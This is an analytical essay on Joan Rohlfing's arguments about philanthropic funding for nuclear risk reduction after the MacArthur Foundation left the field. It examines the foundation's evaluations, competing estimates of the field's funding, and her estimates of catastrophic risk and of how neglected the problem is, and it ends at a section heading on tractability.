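# Joan Rohlfing on Philanthropic Funding for Nuclear Risk Reduction After the MacArthur Foundation's Exit

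## Who Joan Rohlfing is and why the MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear field

Joan Rohlfing is an American specialist in nuclear weapons policy. From 2010 to 2025 she was president and chief operating officer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. In 2021 the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of work on nuclear risk, announced that it would leave the field. "It's a big blow for the field," Rohlfing told Politico that July, and the Arms Control Association repeated the remark the same week in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. She argued that philanthropic funding had been far too small for the stakes even before MacArthur withdrew. She made this argument to the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Many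 of its donors worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

Philanthropic funding here means grants from private foundations and donors to civil society groups that work on nuclear policy, such as think tanks, university centres and advocacy groups. These groups write policy studies, brief officials and legislators, train young specialists, and host meetings between people from countries whose governments are barely talking. (Diplomats call such a meeting "track 2" when only private citizens attend and "track 1.5" when officials join them.) Many of the groups are small. The Arms Control Association had 11.5 full-time staff in 2021 and a budget of $1.6 million, a quarter of it from MacArthur.

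Rohlfing worked in government before joining NTI. By NTI's account, she started in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where she worked on strategic forces policy, and later joined the staff of the House Armed Services Committee. Under President Clinton, she advised the secretary of energy on national security and directed the Energy Department's Office of Nonproliferation and National Security. She spent 1999 and 2000 at the US embassy in New Delhi, advising the ambassador after the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests. In 2000 she was on the original team that drew up NTI's mission. NTI announced in 2025 that she would leave that June to start a company with her son that would use artificial intelligence to reduce nuclear risk. She has since left NTI and is now president of the company, Triastron. Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the Army, became NTI's president and chief executive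 in November 2025, according to NTI (2025).

The media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded NTI, which opened in 2001. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), a careers-advice organisation within effective altruism, Rohlfing said that NTI differs from most of the field because its staff go beyond analysis, piloting ideas and expanding the ones that work. Biosecurity took up about half of NTI's capacity. NTI was also one of the largest recipients of MacArthur's grants, so Rohlfing was defending her own organisation's income as well as that of the rest of the field. The point about the grants comes from the Politico story, which a questioner quoted in Rohlfing's *AMA* (2021), an open question session she held with effective altruists that December.

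### From a standing programme to a Big Bet

The MacArthur Foundation set up its nuclear programme in 1984. According to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, board member Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, led the programme's creation largely out of personal interest. One grant sent American environmentalists and scientists to take joint measurements aboard a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles, and the results later informed weapons monitoring. Grantees also supplied many of the ideas behind Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American programme that paid to dismantle former Soviet weapons.

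*Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation that the MacArthur Foundation commissioned, puts the foundation's nuclear spending at $460 million over three decades, before the last phase began. That phase was part of a 2015 reorganisation of much of MacArthur's grantmaking into Big Bets, large time-limited programmes that each aimed at one ambitious goal. The nuclear Big Bet ran from 2015 to 2020 and cost about $100 million. The evaluation counted 228 grants to 88 organisations, with an average grant of a little over $440,000. Elsewhere, the foundation gives a total of roughly $550 million since 1984, which is close to the sum of the two spending figures.

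Sources disagree about when MacArthur first announced its exit. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* dates the first announcement to late 2020. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who were then running the programme, date it to February 2021, and Rohlfing also places it early that year. To soften the exit, MacArthur funded a capstone, a final round of about $30 million for 2021 to 2023. The first 28 recipients got $21.3 million. The largest share, $9.2 million, went to sustaining existing organisations and dialogues. The rest went to recruiting new people, research that challenges nuclear deterrence (preventing nuclear attack by threatening nuclear retaliation), and work on the links between nuclear power and climate policy. In August 2022 MacArthur announced the last 14 grants, worth over $6 million, in *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final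 Grantees*. The programme closed at the end of 2023.

Rohlfing and MacArthur describe the goal of the Big Bet differently, which matters for judging whether it failed. Rohlfing told 80,000 Hours that the foundation hoped to end the production of all fissile material worldwide over five years. MacArthur's goal was wider and its timetable longer. It wanted states to stop producing weapons-usable material (highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium) and to eliminate their stockpiles. Its plan called for a stable "nuclear regime" (the treaties, institutions and habits of conduct through which states manage nuclear risk) by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the material by 2030. The Arms Control Association gives a third version, in which production would end and stockpiles would be gone by 2025.

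Timing may partly explain why the two accounts differ. MacArthur's board approved the plan containing the 2025 and 2030 dates only in the first half of 2019, more than three years after it endorsed the Big Bet, and the original pitch may well have been closer to Rohlfing's version. Her account makes the goal look close to impossible from the start. MacArthur's version at least had intermediate steps, though the last still depended on every nuclear-armed state.

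### What the evaluators found

MacArthur hired the consultancy ORS Impact in November 2017 to track the Big Bet, and Gienapp and colleagues reported the results in September 2020. They asked whether the strategy's reasoning was sound, whether outside conditions still offered opportunities, and whether progress so far gave a "line of sight" to the goals, by which they meant a clear likelihood of reaching them.

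The evidence dates from May 2019 to June 2020. The evaluators interviewed grantees, government officials and outside experts, surveyed grantees and other nuclear funders, and collected data on stockpiles. One subcontractor analysed what members of Congress said in public about nuclear issues, and another scored their legislative record across six Congresses. Much of the evidence about influence came from the grantees themselves. Officials confirmed some of it in interviews, but the evaluators had only a survey of grantees as evidence for parts of the work on US weapons policy.

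They credited grantees with more than one might expect from a programme that was about to close. The clearest cases concerned material:

- In South Carolina the Energy Department was building a plant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Grantees had argued for years that the plan was dangerous and wasteful, and by 2014 the projected cost had grown from $1.5 billion to $30 billion. The government closed the project in 2018.
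- Congress began funding research into submarine reactors that run on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. It gave $5 million a year from 2016 and raised that to $10 million in 2019.
- Japan's government acknowledged in 2018 that it needed to draw down its plutonium stockpile, and a policy statement later that year took up some of one grantee's specific recommendations.

In Congress, the Big Bet had paid for 18 fellowships in members' offices. Members who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate's most recent session, but Gienapp and colleagues cautioned that members who already cared about the subject may have been the ones who wanted fellows. Abroad, grantees kept informal channels open with Russia, Iran and North Korea while official contact decreased. The evaluators called most of this progress "palliative", meaning that it slowed a decline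 without reversing it.

The strategy was to use good analysis and regular dialogue to produce better-informed officials, who would help to stabilise the regime. A stable regime would then make a global agreement on material possible. Gienapp and colleagues found good evidence that the analysis and dialogue had better informed officials, but little that this had helped to stabilise the regime. On two of their four measures, the regime had remained stable. No new country had acquired nuclear weapons and the number of weapons had not changed much, but they could not connect either fact to the grants. The regime did badly on the other two measures. The United States had withdrawn from the nuclear deal with Iran and from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, was leaving the Open Skies agreement on surveillance flights, and might let New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian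 arsenals, lapse. Policymakers also described the regime as unstable.

There was no obvious route to an agreement by 2030 without a stable regime by 2025. A proposed treaty to end production of weapons-usable material had stalled at the United Nations for reasons grantees could do little about. The stockpiles had hardly changed. Between 2015 and 2019, the world's highly enriched uranium fell from about 1,370 to 1,315 tonnes and its separated plutonium rose from about 505 to 520 tonnes, but both changes were roughly as small as the uncertainty in the estimates.

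Gienapp and colleagues also faulted the design, because grants were scattered over many topics and several grantees had not known the overall strategy when they took the money. But they expected MacArthur to continue, and none of their findings or recommendations advised it to leave the field. They recommended that it refine its plan for "the next period of work" and listed openings it could still pursue, including the disposal of surplus American material and rules for new types of reactor.

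### Rohlfing's explanation

Rohlfing told 80,000 Hours that the 2016 US election had "completely upended the window for change", and that MacArthur's new president was right to conclude that the Big Bet would not work. She asked why the foundation did not then choose a different set of nuclear investments.

Rohlfing attributes the exit mostly to changes in personnel. The new president, John Palfrey, had his own priorities and, she says, little knowledge of nuclear issues or personal investment in them. The board had lost whatever nuclear expertise it once had, and the lead programme officer left at around the same time for a senior post at another foundation. By mid-2020, she said in her question session, MacArthur had "no champions left" to argue for the nuclear portfolio, and the money went to climate and social justice. Her account is a well-informed outsider's inference, and she prefaced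 it by saying that she could not speak for the foundation.

The programme's own history makes Rohlfing's explanation more believable. If MacArthur entered the field in 1984 largely because one board member cared about it, the absence of any such person in 2020 could plausibly have ended the programme. The Carnegie Corporation of New York is a partial counterexample. Carl Robichaud, who joined Rohlfing on stage after her London talk, *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing at Effective Altruism Global* (2021), had led Carnegie's nuclear grantmaking since 2008 and left in July 2021, but Inside Philanthropy still counted Carnegie among the field's leading funders afterwards. So the departure of a programme officer does not by itself end a portfolio, and the president and the board are probably the most important parts of her explanation.

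The evaluation supports her on the election but adds a complication. In response to Donald Trump's victory, MacArthur's board approved a shift of money in 2017 towards protecting the nuclear regime, assuming that grantees could help hold the treaties together until the 2020 election or until conditions improved. It left the expected outcomes largely unchanged. Then Joe Biden won, and Washington and Moscow extended New START in February 2021, the month MacArthur's staff say they announced the exit. Gienapp and colleagues had warned that a Biden victory would not repair relations with Russia or undo the treaty withdrawals, so the foundation had reason to doubt that the opening was large. Still, it had funded several years of efforts to preserve the treaties and left just as the political change it had been waiting for arrived.

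Rohlfing's sharpest claim concerns the decision to stop nuclear funding altogether: "They never did offer an explanation for that decision." MacArthur's public statements support her, although the foundation did give a reason for ending the Big Bet. Chang and colleagues wrote that they could see no line of sight to the strategy's goals within the Big Bet's timeframe, and Chang told Inside Philanthropy much the same. That reason cannot also explain leaving the field, because MacArthur itself ruled out using the evidence that way. In its summary of the evaluation, the foundation described the report as one of several inputs to its review, said that it did not assess the wider nuclear field, and called any broader application of the findings a misuse.

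Big Bets, however, are designed to end. Chang told Inside Philanthropy that all of them would do so in the coming years, on varying schedules. The nuclear Big Bet grew out of a standing programme on international peace and security, through which MacArthur had funded nuclear work before 2015. Once the bet ended, any further nuclear work would have needed a new decision and someone inside the foundation to push for it. MacArthur has not given this explanation, but if it is roughly right, the foundation made the decisive choice in 2015, under its previous president, and the shortage of champions that Rohlfing describes led to the exit mainly because the funding would now end unless someone acted to renew it.

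### Other readings of the exit

Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that "fashions change in grant making" and that MacArthur had grown tired of the subject. In his account, MacArthur had judged its programme by whether it could end the production of bomb material, which he considered a bad test. When the problem predictably persisted, the foundation moved on to homelessness, which he expected to persist too. (Rohlfing names climate and social justice as the beneficiaries, but both say that new leadership preferred other causes.) Krepon argued that large problems need steady management, and that every year without a nuclear disaster counts as a success for the people who fund that work. Mitchel Wallerstein, a former MacArthur vice president who had overseen its international grants, replied that he was shocked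 and agreed that the decision was shortsighted.

Krepon's argument about the test is persuasive, because a foundation learns very little from missing a goal outside its grantees' control. But his own standard would never give a funder reason to stop. Nuclear weapons went unused both in years when foundations gave generously and in years when they did not, and Gienapp and colleagues could not trace even the stable number of nuclear-armed states to MacArthur's grants. The South Carolina and Japanese cases are better evidence for continued funding than the absence of nuclear war.

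The Arms Control Association came closest to Rohlfing's view. The association found it "puzzling" that MacArthur, having decided that one goal was out of reach, did not turn to parts of its nuclear work where it could see a way to results. The evaluation lends some support to that suggestion, since the national decisions on plutonium and submarine fuel were such results. The association, NTI and the Stimson Center were all MacArthur grantees, so their agreement counts for less than three independent opinions would.

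A contributor to The Hill guessed instead that MacArthur's board may have lost faith in the cautious, step-by-step approach to arms control, as several other foundations that left the field apparently had. The capstone only partly supports this. MacArthur funded research to challenge deterrence theory, which suggests some impatience with the field's usual thinking, but it gave the largest share of the first grants to established organisations to continue their existing work.

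Rohlfing partly blamed her own field. In the question session, she called MacArthur's departure a wake-up call and said nuclear specialists had not made the issue relevant to lay audiences or connected it to their daily lives. The evaluators had noticed the same weakness. Less than 1 percent of public statements by members of Congress between 2016 and 2019 were about nuclear issues, and several people whom Gienapp and colleagues interviewed thought public pressure was needed alongside briefings for officials. The Big Bet funded almost no work to build that pressure. MacArthur had assumed from the beginning that reaching the public would be difficult and expensive, with little certainty of affecting policy, so it spent its money on access to officials.

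## How much money the field lost

In 2021 and 2022, as people tried to measure the gap MacArthur would leave, their estimates of annual philanthropic funding for nuclear work ranged from $47 million to $85 million. Rohlfing used two quite different totals within four months. Most of the figures come at least partly from one database, which the Peace and Security Funders Group (a network of grantmakers) compiles with Candid, a nonprofit that collects grant data. The totals seem to differ mainly because people picked different years and treated anonymous donors differently.

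In her London talk in October 2021, Rohlfing said that MacArthur's exit was cutting funding of roughly $85 million a year by 45 percent, "by their own analysis". In February 2022 she told 80,000 Hours that MacArthur had been giving $18 to $20 million a year in a field that averaged about $60 million. She added that a second donor, whom she could not name, had left after giving NTI about $15 million a year. She said the two departures together looked like a loss of 45 to 50 percent.

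Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, quoted two more estimates when it announced its own nuclear programme in 2022. Alexandra Toma, who ran the Funders Group, published the most detailed public account that June. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022), she attributed about $15 million of a $47 million total to MacArthur. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the donor-advice charity Founders Pledge, later used the same total in another interview with 80,000 Hours.

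| Date | Source | Annual total | MacArthur's part | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Rohlfing | about $85 million | 45% (implies $38 million) | Philanthropic money for civil society groups before the exit |
| February 2022 | Rohlfing, to 80,000 Hours | about $60 million | $18–20 million | An average over several years, apparently without the unnamed NTI donor |
| 2022 | Longview Philanthropy, from the Funders Group's index | $51.9 million | 54% (implies $28 million) | Grants tracked for 2018 only |
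| 2022 | Longview Philanthropy, from MacArthur's evaluators | $81 million | 45% (implies $36 million) | MacArthur's own records combined with the index |
| June 2022 | Toma | about $47 million | about $15 million | Funders Group data; MacArthur's part is a 2014–2020 average |
| about 2024 | Ruhl, to 80,000 Hours | about $47 million | $15 million (implied) | A recent average, given as a point estimate |

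### Where the 45 percent came from

Rohlfing's October figures imply a loss of about $38 million a year (45 percent of $85 million), roughly twice what MacArthur actually gave. Gienapp and colleagues counted $100.8 million in grants between October 2014 and June 2020, or about $17.5 million a year. Rohlfing's figures would also leave the field with $47 million after the exit, the same amount Toma thought it had before.

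Her source was probably the funding analysis that MacArthur supplied for the 2020 evaluation, since Longview took the same 45 percent from the evaluators, as a share of an $81 million field. The analysis combined MacArthur's internal records with the Funders Group's data on everyone else, and those data ended in 2018. That seems to have been an exceptional year. A forecasting question from about 2022, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists the database's totals as follows:

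- 2016: $45.9 million
- 2017: $72.9 million
- 2018: $83.7 million
- 2019: $49.8 million
- 2020: $33.5 million
- 2021: $27.2 million

The 2018 total is close to both $81 million and $85 million, so the simplest explanation is that Rohlfing presented figures for the peak year as the usual level. If the database counts a multi-year grant entirely in the year of the award, as grant databases often do, it could show $36 million from MacArthur for 2018 even if the foundation paid out far less that year. Her February total looks more like an average, since the figures for 2016 to 2020 average $57 million, close to her $60 million. These explanations are inferences, because she did not say in either case which years she meant.

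The database is also less reliable than its precise figures make it look. Longview's post gives its 2018 total as $51.9 million, while the forecasting question gives $83.7 million. Either funders reported another $30 million late or the two searches defined nuclear work differently. Gienapp and colleagues warned that funders report their own grants and that anonymous donors do not appear.

### The unnamed donor

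The gap in the data on anonymous donors affects Rohlfing's second estimate. MacArthur's $18 to $20 million plus the other donor's $15 million comes to $33 to $35 million, or 55 to 58 percent of a $60 million field. That is more than the 45 to 50 percent she gave. But if the $60 million excludes anonymous gifts, the other donor's $15 million should be added to the total, and the loss is then 44 to 47 percent of $75 million. She probably calculated it this way.

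Rohlfing uses the figure of 45 percent in both accounts, but in October it was MacArthur's share alone and in February it was the combined share of two donors, so the second figure does not confirm the first. 80,000 Hours ran the talk and the interview in a single episode, so its listeners heard both.

Rohlfing is the only source for the second donor, and nobody outside NTI can check the amount. It is also unclear how much of the money was for nuclear work, because biosecurity took up about half of NTI's capacity. If only half of the $15 million was for nuclear work, the combined loss would be about 40 percent.

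Estimates of MacArthur's share agree more closely than estimates of total funding. The share is 30 to 33 percent on Rohlfing's February figures and 32 percent on Toma's. Adding the unnamed donor to Rohlfing's total would lower her figure to about a quarter. "About a third" is a fair summary of MacArthur's share of publicly visible funding, and Longview's "roughly half" was probably too high for normal years.

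### A gap of $5 million or $15 million

Toma expected MacArthur's exit to leave a shortfall of only about $5 million a year after 2023. Ruhl said it would bring the field down to about $32 million, a shortfall of $15 million. They agree about how much MacArthur had been giving. Their estimates differ because only Toma subtracts from the loss the $10 million a year she expected from Longview, which would leave the field with $42 million.

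Ruhl's $47 million figure only weakly confirms Toma's, because it probably comes from the same data. Ruhl's employer had advised the fund that paid for Toma's paper with a $2,000 grant, according to Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*. Ruhl also told listeners to imagine uncertainty ranges around his numbers.

Longview's $10 million was less certain than it looks in Toma's subtraction. Longview Philanthropy said it had no fixed budget but, as rough guidance, could fund $10 million of work if its staff found or created enough good opportunities. Toma listed Longview's future spending among her main uncertainties. Her $5 million is therefore best read as the gap if Longview, the largest new funder, spent the full $10 million, and $15 million as the gap if no one replaced any of the lost money.

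Neither figure applies to 2022 or 2023. Toma expected the capstone to pay out about $10 million a year until the end of 2023, so another $10 million from Longview might have raised the total slightly for a while. The MacArthur Foundation expected the last projects it funded to finish in 2024, so some groups would not have felt the full loss until then. When Rohlfing told her London audience in October 2021 that the field was "starving" and "shedding people", most of the MacArthur money had not yet stopped. She must have been partly describing an older decline, and she said herself that funders had been leaving steadily since the end of the Cold War.

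### Why the totals understate the harm

Even a complete recovery in total funding would not by itself have replaced what each group lost. Toma mapped which funders supported which groups between 2014 and 2020, and found that MacArthur had given substantial sums to some of the largest organisations and had also supported a number of groups with few other major funders. Gienapp and colleagues counted at least 17 funders that each gave $1 million or more a year between 2015 and 2018, but a group that had relied on MacArthur would still have to persuade one of the others to support it. New funders also have their own priorities. Longview's first grant, of $1.6 million, went mainly towards policies to stop conflicts between major powers escalating into nuclear war, so it would do little for a group that works on plutonium.

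The loss threatened small groups most. The Arms Control Association got a quarter of its budget, $400,000 a year, from MacArthur as general support, which an organisation can spend on salaries and rent as well as on particular projects. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another Washington group, was in a similar position. Its director, the former congressman John Tierney, wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" that July. In *'A big blow'*, Tierney (2021) said that the centre would lose its largest grant, $335,000 a year, which was 28 percent of its budget of around $1.2 million.

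MacArthur's money was also easier to use than most because it came in large amounts over several years with few restrictions. Toma argued that without such funding, groups find it hard to take risks, attract talent or plan ahead. The same amount in short project grants would therefore be less useful to recipients.

Grantees later gave a more mixed account. For Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding*, published in 2024, a reporter asked recipients of all four of MacArthur's Big Bets about the end of their funding, and the nuclear groups described the most severe difficulties. Rachel Bronson, president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said the wind-down "will prove and is proving disruptive", though she was grateful for three years' notice. Emma Belcher, who had led MacArthur's nuclear programme before moving to the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller nuclear grantmaker,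 called MacArthur's exit a setback but blamed the scarcity of funders more than any single departure.

Tierney, by contrast, now said that his centre was "very stable" and would "adjust accordingly". That is hard to reconcile with his 2021 letter, unless the centre had since found other money. He had reasons to slant both statements, since a fundraising appeal works better if the need sounds urgent, and few donors want to support an organisation that looks close to failing. The budget figures are better evidence than either statement, and they show a serious loss that a group could survive if it had time to replace the income.

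Toma's paper also gives a reason not to count every lost dollar as harm. She thought some funders kept favourite grantees on "philanthropic life-support", with enough money to survive but too little to achieve much. For some groups, she thought, this might be the right moment to merge or close. But she was very confident that the withdrawal would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible" brain drain.

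### What the capstone evaluation found

The best evidence on that prediction is the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). MacArthur again partnered with ORS Impact, which had evaluated the Big Bet. Between December 2022 and July 2024, the evaluators interviewed 68 people, including grantees, other funders and nuclear experts.

The part of the capstone meant to keep established organisations going had given $12.8 million to ten of them. The evaluators gave it their highest rating, "good progress". All ten organisations had taken steps to raise money, and nearly half had found some replacement funding. Most still worried about whether they could carry on as before. A couple thought their organisation or the field was in crisis, a couple were confident, and most were anxious but hopeful.

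The rating is more encouraging than the findings behind it. MacArthur could largely meet its goal of offering these organisations flexible support by making the grants. "Some" replacement funding could mean almost any amount, and more than half of the ten had found none, even though they were well known and had years to look. MacArthur also commissioned the evaluation, and grantees who hope a funder might return have a reason not to criticise it.

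Newcomers may have done worse. The capstone spent $5.5 million to bring new people and organisations into the field, and the evaluators judged progress there mixed. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Toma predicted this sort of loss, but the evaluators did not count the departures, so these accounts fall well short of showing a massive brain drain.

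They described a field that was good at producing research but weak in most other respects. It had no shared identity, the same people had led it for decades, and it had built little public support for its policies. MacArthur's money had not fixed these problems, but having less of it would presumably make them harder to fix. MacArthur's own staff concluded that a foundation should plan the end of a programme from the start and be clear about it with grantees.

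### Funding since MacArthur left

No total for the whole field after 2021 appears to be available, so Toma's and Ruhl's forecasts remain untested. Even the $27.2 million listed for 2021 is doubtful. When Gienapp and colleagues wrote in September 2020, the latest comprehensive data were for 2018, so the figures for 2020 and 2021, copied down in about 2022, were probably incomplete. They are poor evidence that funding had fallen by two-thirds since 2018, especially as MacArthur was still making grants.

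There is no good public count of closures or redundancies either. Toma mentioned in June 2022 that two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, were about to merge, but she did not connect the merger with MacArthur.

The remaining funders are smaller. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which describes itself as the largest one left, has given more than $160 million over four decades. MacArthur gave $130.2 million in less than ten years through the Big Bet and the capstone, by Inside Philanthropy's count. In a recent round of grants, Carnegie listed twenty organisations that would each receive between $300,000 and $800,000, for a total of at least $6 million. Eight of those grants came from a joint call for proposals with Longview, Founders Pledge and other funders, so adding Carnegie's total to theirs would count some money twice. MacArthur may not have left permanently. Its president,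 Palfrey, told Inside Philanthropy that he expected the foundation to remain in climate work under a different strategy, and likewise in "the Peace and Security field", but he did not say whether this would include nuclear grants.

The joint call gives some idea of how much work lacks funding. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the first round drew nearly 500 applications, including more than $68 million in proposals that the funders considered promising. The funders awarded $5.4 million, turning down about 92 percent of the promising work by value. The $68 million is more than Toma thought the entire field received in a year. It does not measure how much money the field lost when MacArthur left, because groups often send the same project to several funders and would have made many of the proposals even if MacArthur had stayed.

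## Whether nuclear risk reduction is neglected relative to its stakes

Rohlfing argued in London that nuclear risk reduction had far too little money. If she is right, losing a third of its grants matters more than it would in a field with more money than it could use well. She based her argument on the three criteria effective altruists use to compare causes: importance (how much harm a problem could do), neglectedness (how few resources it receives relative to its size) and tractability (how much of it more resources could solve). Her case for importance holds up even if her risk estimate is several times too high. Her case for tractability is weaker, and the value of a grant depends heavily on tractability.

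### How likely a catastrophe is

Rohlfing is concerned about what she calls a global catastrophic nuclear event. She means a nuclear exchange with worldwide effects so severe and lasting that it could alter civilisation's course and threaten its long-term survival. In October 2021 she put the chance of one at about 0.5 percent a year, which she considered conservative. She said this came to 40 percent over the 79 years left in the century.

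The 40 percent figure is a little too high because it was calculated by adding up 79 yearly risks of 0.5 percent, rather than multiplying the chances of getting through each year safely. A 99.5 percent chance of safety each year gives a 67 percent chance of reaching the end of the century without a catastrophe, and so about a 33 percent chance of at least one. The correction hardly affects her argument, since a one-in-three chance is also intolerable.

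The 0.5 percent itself is harder to defend. In her December question session, Rohlfing called any such figure "a judgment call". She said engineers can calculate how often a machine will fail from data on its past performance, but the nuclear system is too complex and too dependent on politics for that. She gave four grounds for her estimate: her experience working inside the system, its record of accidents and false warnings, a decline in the US military's culture of nuclear control after the Cold War, and her knowledge of conflict between great powers. These are good reasons to worry, but they do not show why the figure should be 0.5 percent rather than, say, 0.2 percent.

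Her estimate also changed considerably. In the same session, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine, she said the current risk might be ten times higher, or 5 percent a year while the tension lasted. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded, she told 80,000 Hours that she would at least double the original figure, to 1 percent. These revisions are compatible, since the first was an upper guess and the second a minimum, but they span a very wide range. She also described a blind poll of NTI staff in which many colleagues put the chance of a major nuclear event by 2100 at 90 to 95 percent, equivalent to roughly 3 to 4 percent a year.

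History provides a weak check on these numbers. At a risk of 0.5 percent a year, the world would have had a 70 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe between the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and Rohlfing's talk. Her estimate is therefore consistent with the record, though a much lower one would be too. At 3 percent a year, the chance would have been 11 percent. Her colleagues may expect the future to be more dangerous than the past, but they would need to explain why it should be several times more dangerous.

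Surveys of forecasters give lower figures than Rohlfing's. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the median answer was 5 percent among nuclear experts and 1 percent among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate geopolitical predictions. Rohlfing's rate implies nearly 10 percent over about the same period. The disagreement is probably larger than these figures suggest, because a war could kill 10 million people without disrupting civilisation in her sense. Forecasters in another exercise, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 percent, below even her long-run average.

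Christopher Ford, a former State Department official who defends nuclear deterrence, would disregard all these numbers. In *Evaluating Contemporary Nuclear Risks* (2025), he doubted that anyone could assess the risk of nuclear war as rigorously as the risk of a bridge collapsing. Rohlfing had said something similar about machines. But donors have to assume some figure, and her main point holds even if that figure is much lower. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) makes the same point with an annual chance of 1 in 1,000, which would compound to nearly 8 percent over 79 years.

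### Why Rohlfing expects deterrence to fail

Strategists worked out nuclear deterrence around 1950 for two powers with slow bombers. Rohlfing argues that deterrence depends on rational leaders, accurate information and equipment that never fails. It now has to work among nine nuclear-armed states whose weapons contain thousands of digital parts. In 2013 a Pentagon advisory board found that American military systems were vulnerable to cyberattack, and she took its report to mean that no technical fix would fully protect nuclear systems.

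Rohlfing thinks a deliberate attack is unlikely, because it would be irrational for any leader, and she worries more about a blunder during a crisis. She told 80,000 Hours about a false alarm in which a training tape led officers to warn the president's national security adviser that several hundred missiles were on the way. A president facing such a warning would have ten minutes at most to decide how to respond. In an undated speech, published by NTI as *Remarks Delivered at the Luxembourg Forum*, she said that some practices meant to strengthen deterrence, such as keeping missiles ready for prompt launch, make such a disaster more likely.

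Defenders of the present system reply that it has worked for more than 70 years. Rohlfing traces the disagreement to two theories of complex organisations, which the Stanford scholar Scott Sagan applied to nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. Under the first, training and backup systems can make a dangerous organisation highly reliable. Under the second, which she accepts, complicated systems eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. Seventy years is too short to settle the question, because both theories allow for a long run without disaster.

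### Extinction or lasting setback

Donors who focus on existential risk also need to know whether civilisation would recover. Rohlfing said that a major exchange could kill tens or even hundreds of millions of people within days. She cited a study projecting that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons would threaten more than 2 billion people with famine. But she told 80,000 Hours that effective altruists were too focused on nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, as the only route to extinction. She wanted them to consider what would happen if power, water, banking and trade all failed together, which almost nobody had studied. Civilisation might lose everything it had gained since the Industrial Revolution, and she did not know whether it would recover.

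Her definition covers a wide range of outcomes and sets no minimum number of deaths. The 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* had separate questions for a nuclear catastrophe, in which 10 percent of humanity dies, and for extinction.

The difference matters greatly to these donors. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work shaped much of effective altruism's thinking on the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a century. His definition includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so it covers a permanent form of the setback Rohlfing fears. If his estimate and her 33 percent are both right, fewer than 1 in 300 of the catastrophes she describes would do permanent damage. She gives no estimate of this share. Her case is therefore strongest for donors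 who want to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths, and much less certain for those who count only permanent losses.

### What counts as spending on the problem

Rohlfing thought philanthropists gave roughly $60 million a year to nuclear work. She compared this with the $5 to $9 billion they gave to climate work in 2019, which is at least 80 times as much. She said that most of the nuclear groups she recommended, or their nuclear programmes, ran on about $2 million a year or less, while the Nature Conservancy alone had a budget of more than $900 million.

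She also noted that the ten largest defence contractors spent about $60 million a year on lobbying, as much as the whole nuclear field received from donors. More recently, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) found in *Premeditated* (2026) that companies working on nuclear weapons spent more than $138 million on lobbyists in the United States and France in 2025. The American share was $134 million, according to the news site Common Dreams. These totals probably overstate lobbying on nuclear weapons, because most of the companies mainly sell other things. By ICAN's count, nuclear weapons brought in 6 percent of Lockheed Martin's revenue and 0.7 percent of Boeing's.

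Governments spend far more on nuclear weapons than philanthropies spend on reducing nuclear risk. ICAN puts the nine nuclear-armed countries' spending at $118.8 billion in 2025, up 19 percent from 2024, including $69.2 billion by the United States. The total is about 2,000 times Rohlfing's figure for philanthropy. ICAN campaigns against nuclear weapons and had to estimate some of the amounts. For China, it assumed that 4 percent of military spending went to nuclear forces. But the American figure alone is more than 1,000 times Rohlfing's figure.

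None of this shows that another dollar would do much good, least of all Rohlfing's remark that Nike spends $3.6 billion a year on advertising. A better test is how much money already goes to the same problem. Rohlfing said the US government spends about $3 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, roughly 50 times what philanthropists give. If government money counts, her own figure makes the problem look much less neglected.

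She replied that the government spends this money on useful things, such as securing nuclear material and supporting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but that there is "almost no investment in building a better system". She did not break down the $3 billion, but her reply fits her view of the danger. Securing material mainly guards against nuclear terrorism, and she thinks a terrorist attack is unlikely to disrupt civilisation unless it sets off a larger war. Governments are also unlikely to pay for much criticism of their own strategy.

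The government's $3 billion should therefore count against some grants more than others. In her reply, she makes a good case that research into alternatives to deterrence is neglected. Her case is much weaker for groups that work on securing plutonium and uranium, because the government already spends heavily on that work, which was central to MacArthur's Big Bet.

Ford would go further and count much of the spending on arsenals, since he thinks stronger American forces are the most important way to reduce nuclear risk. On that view, the problem is hardly neglected. So Rohlfing's claim that it is neglected depends partly on whether she is right about deterrence.

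### What past successes show about tractability

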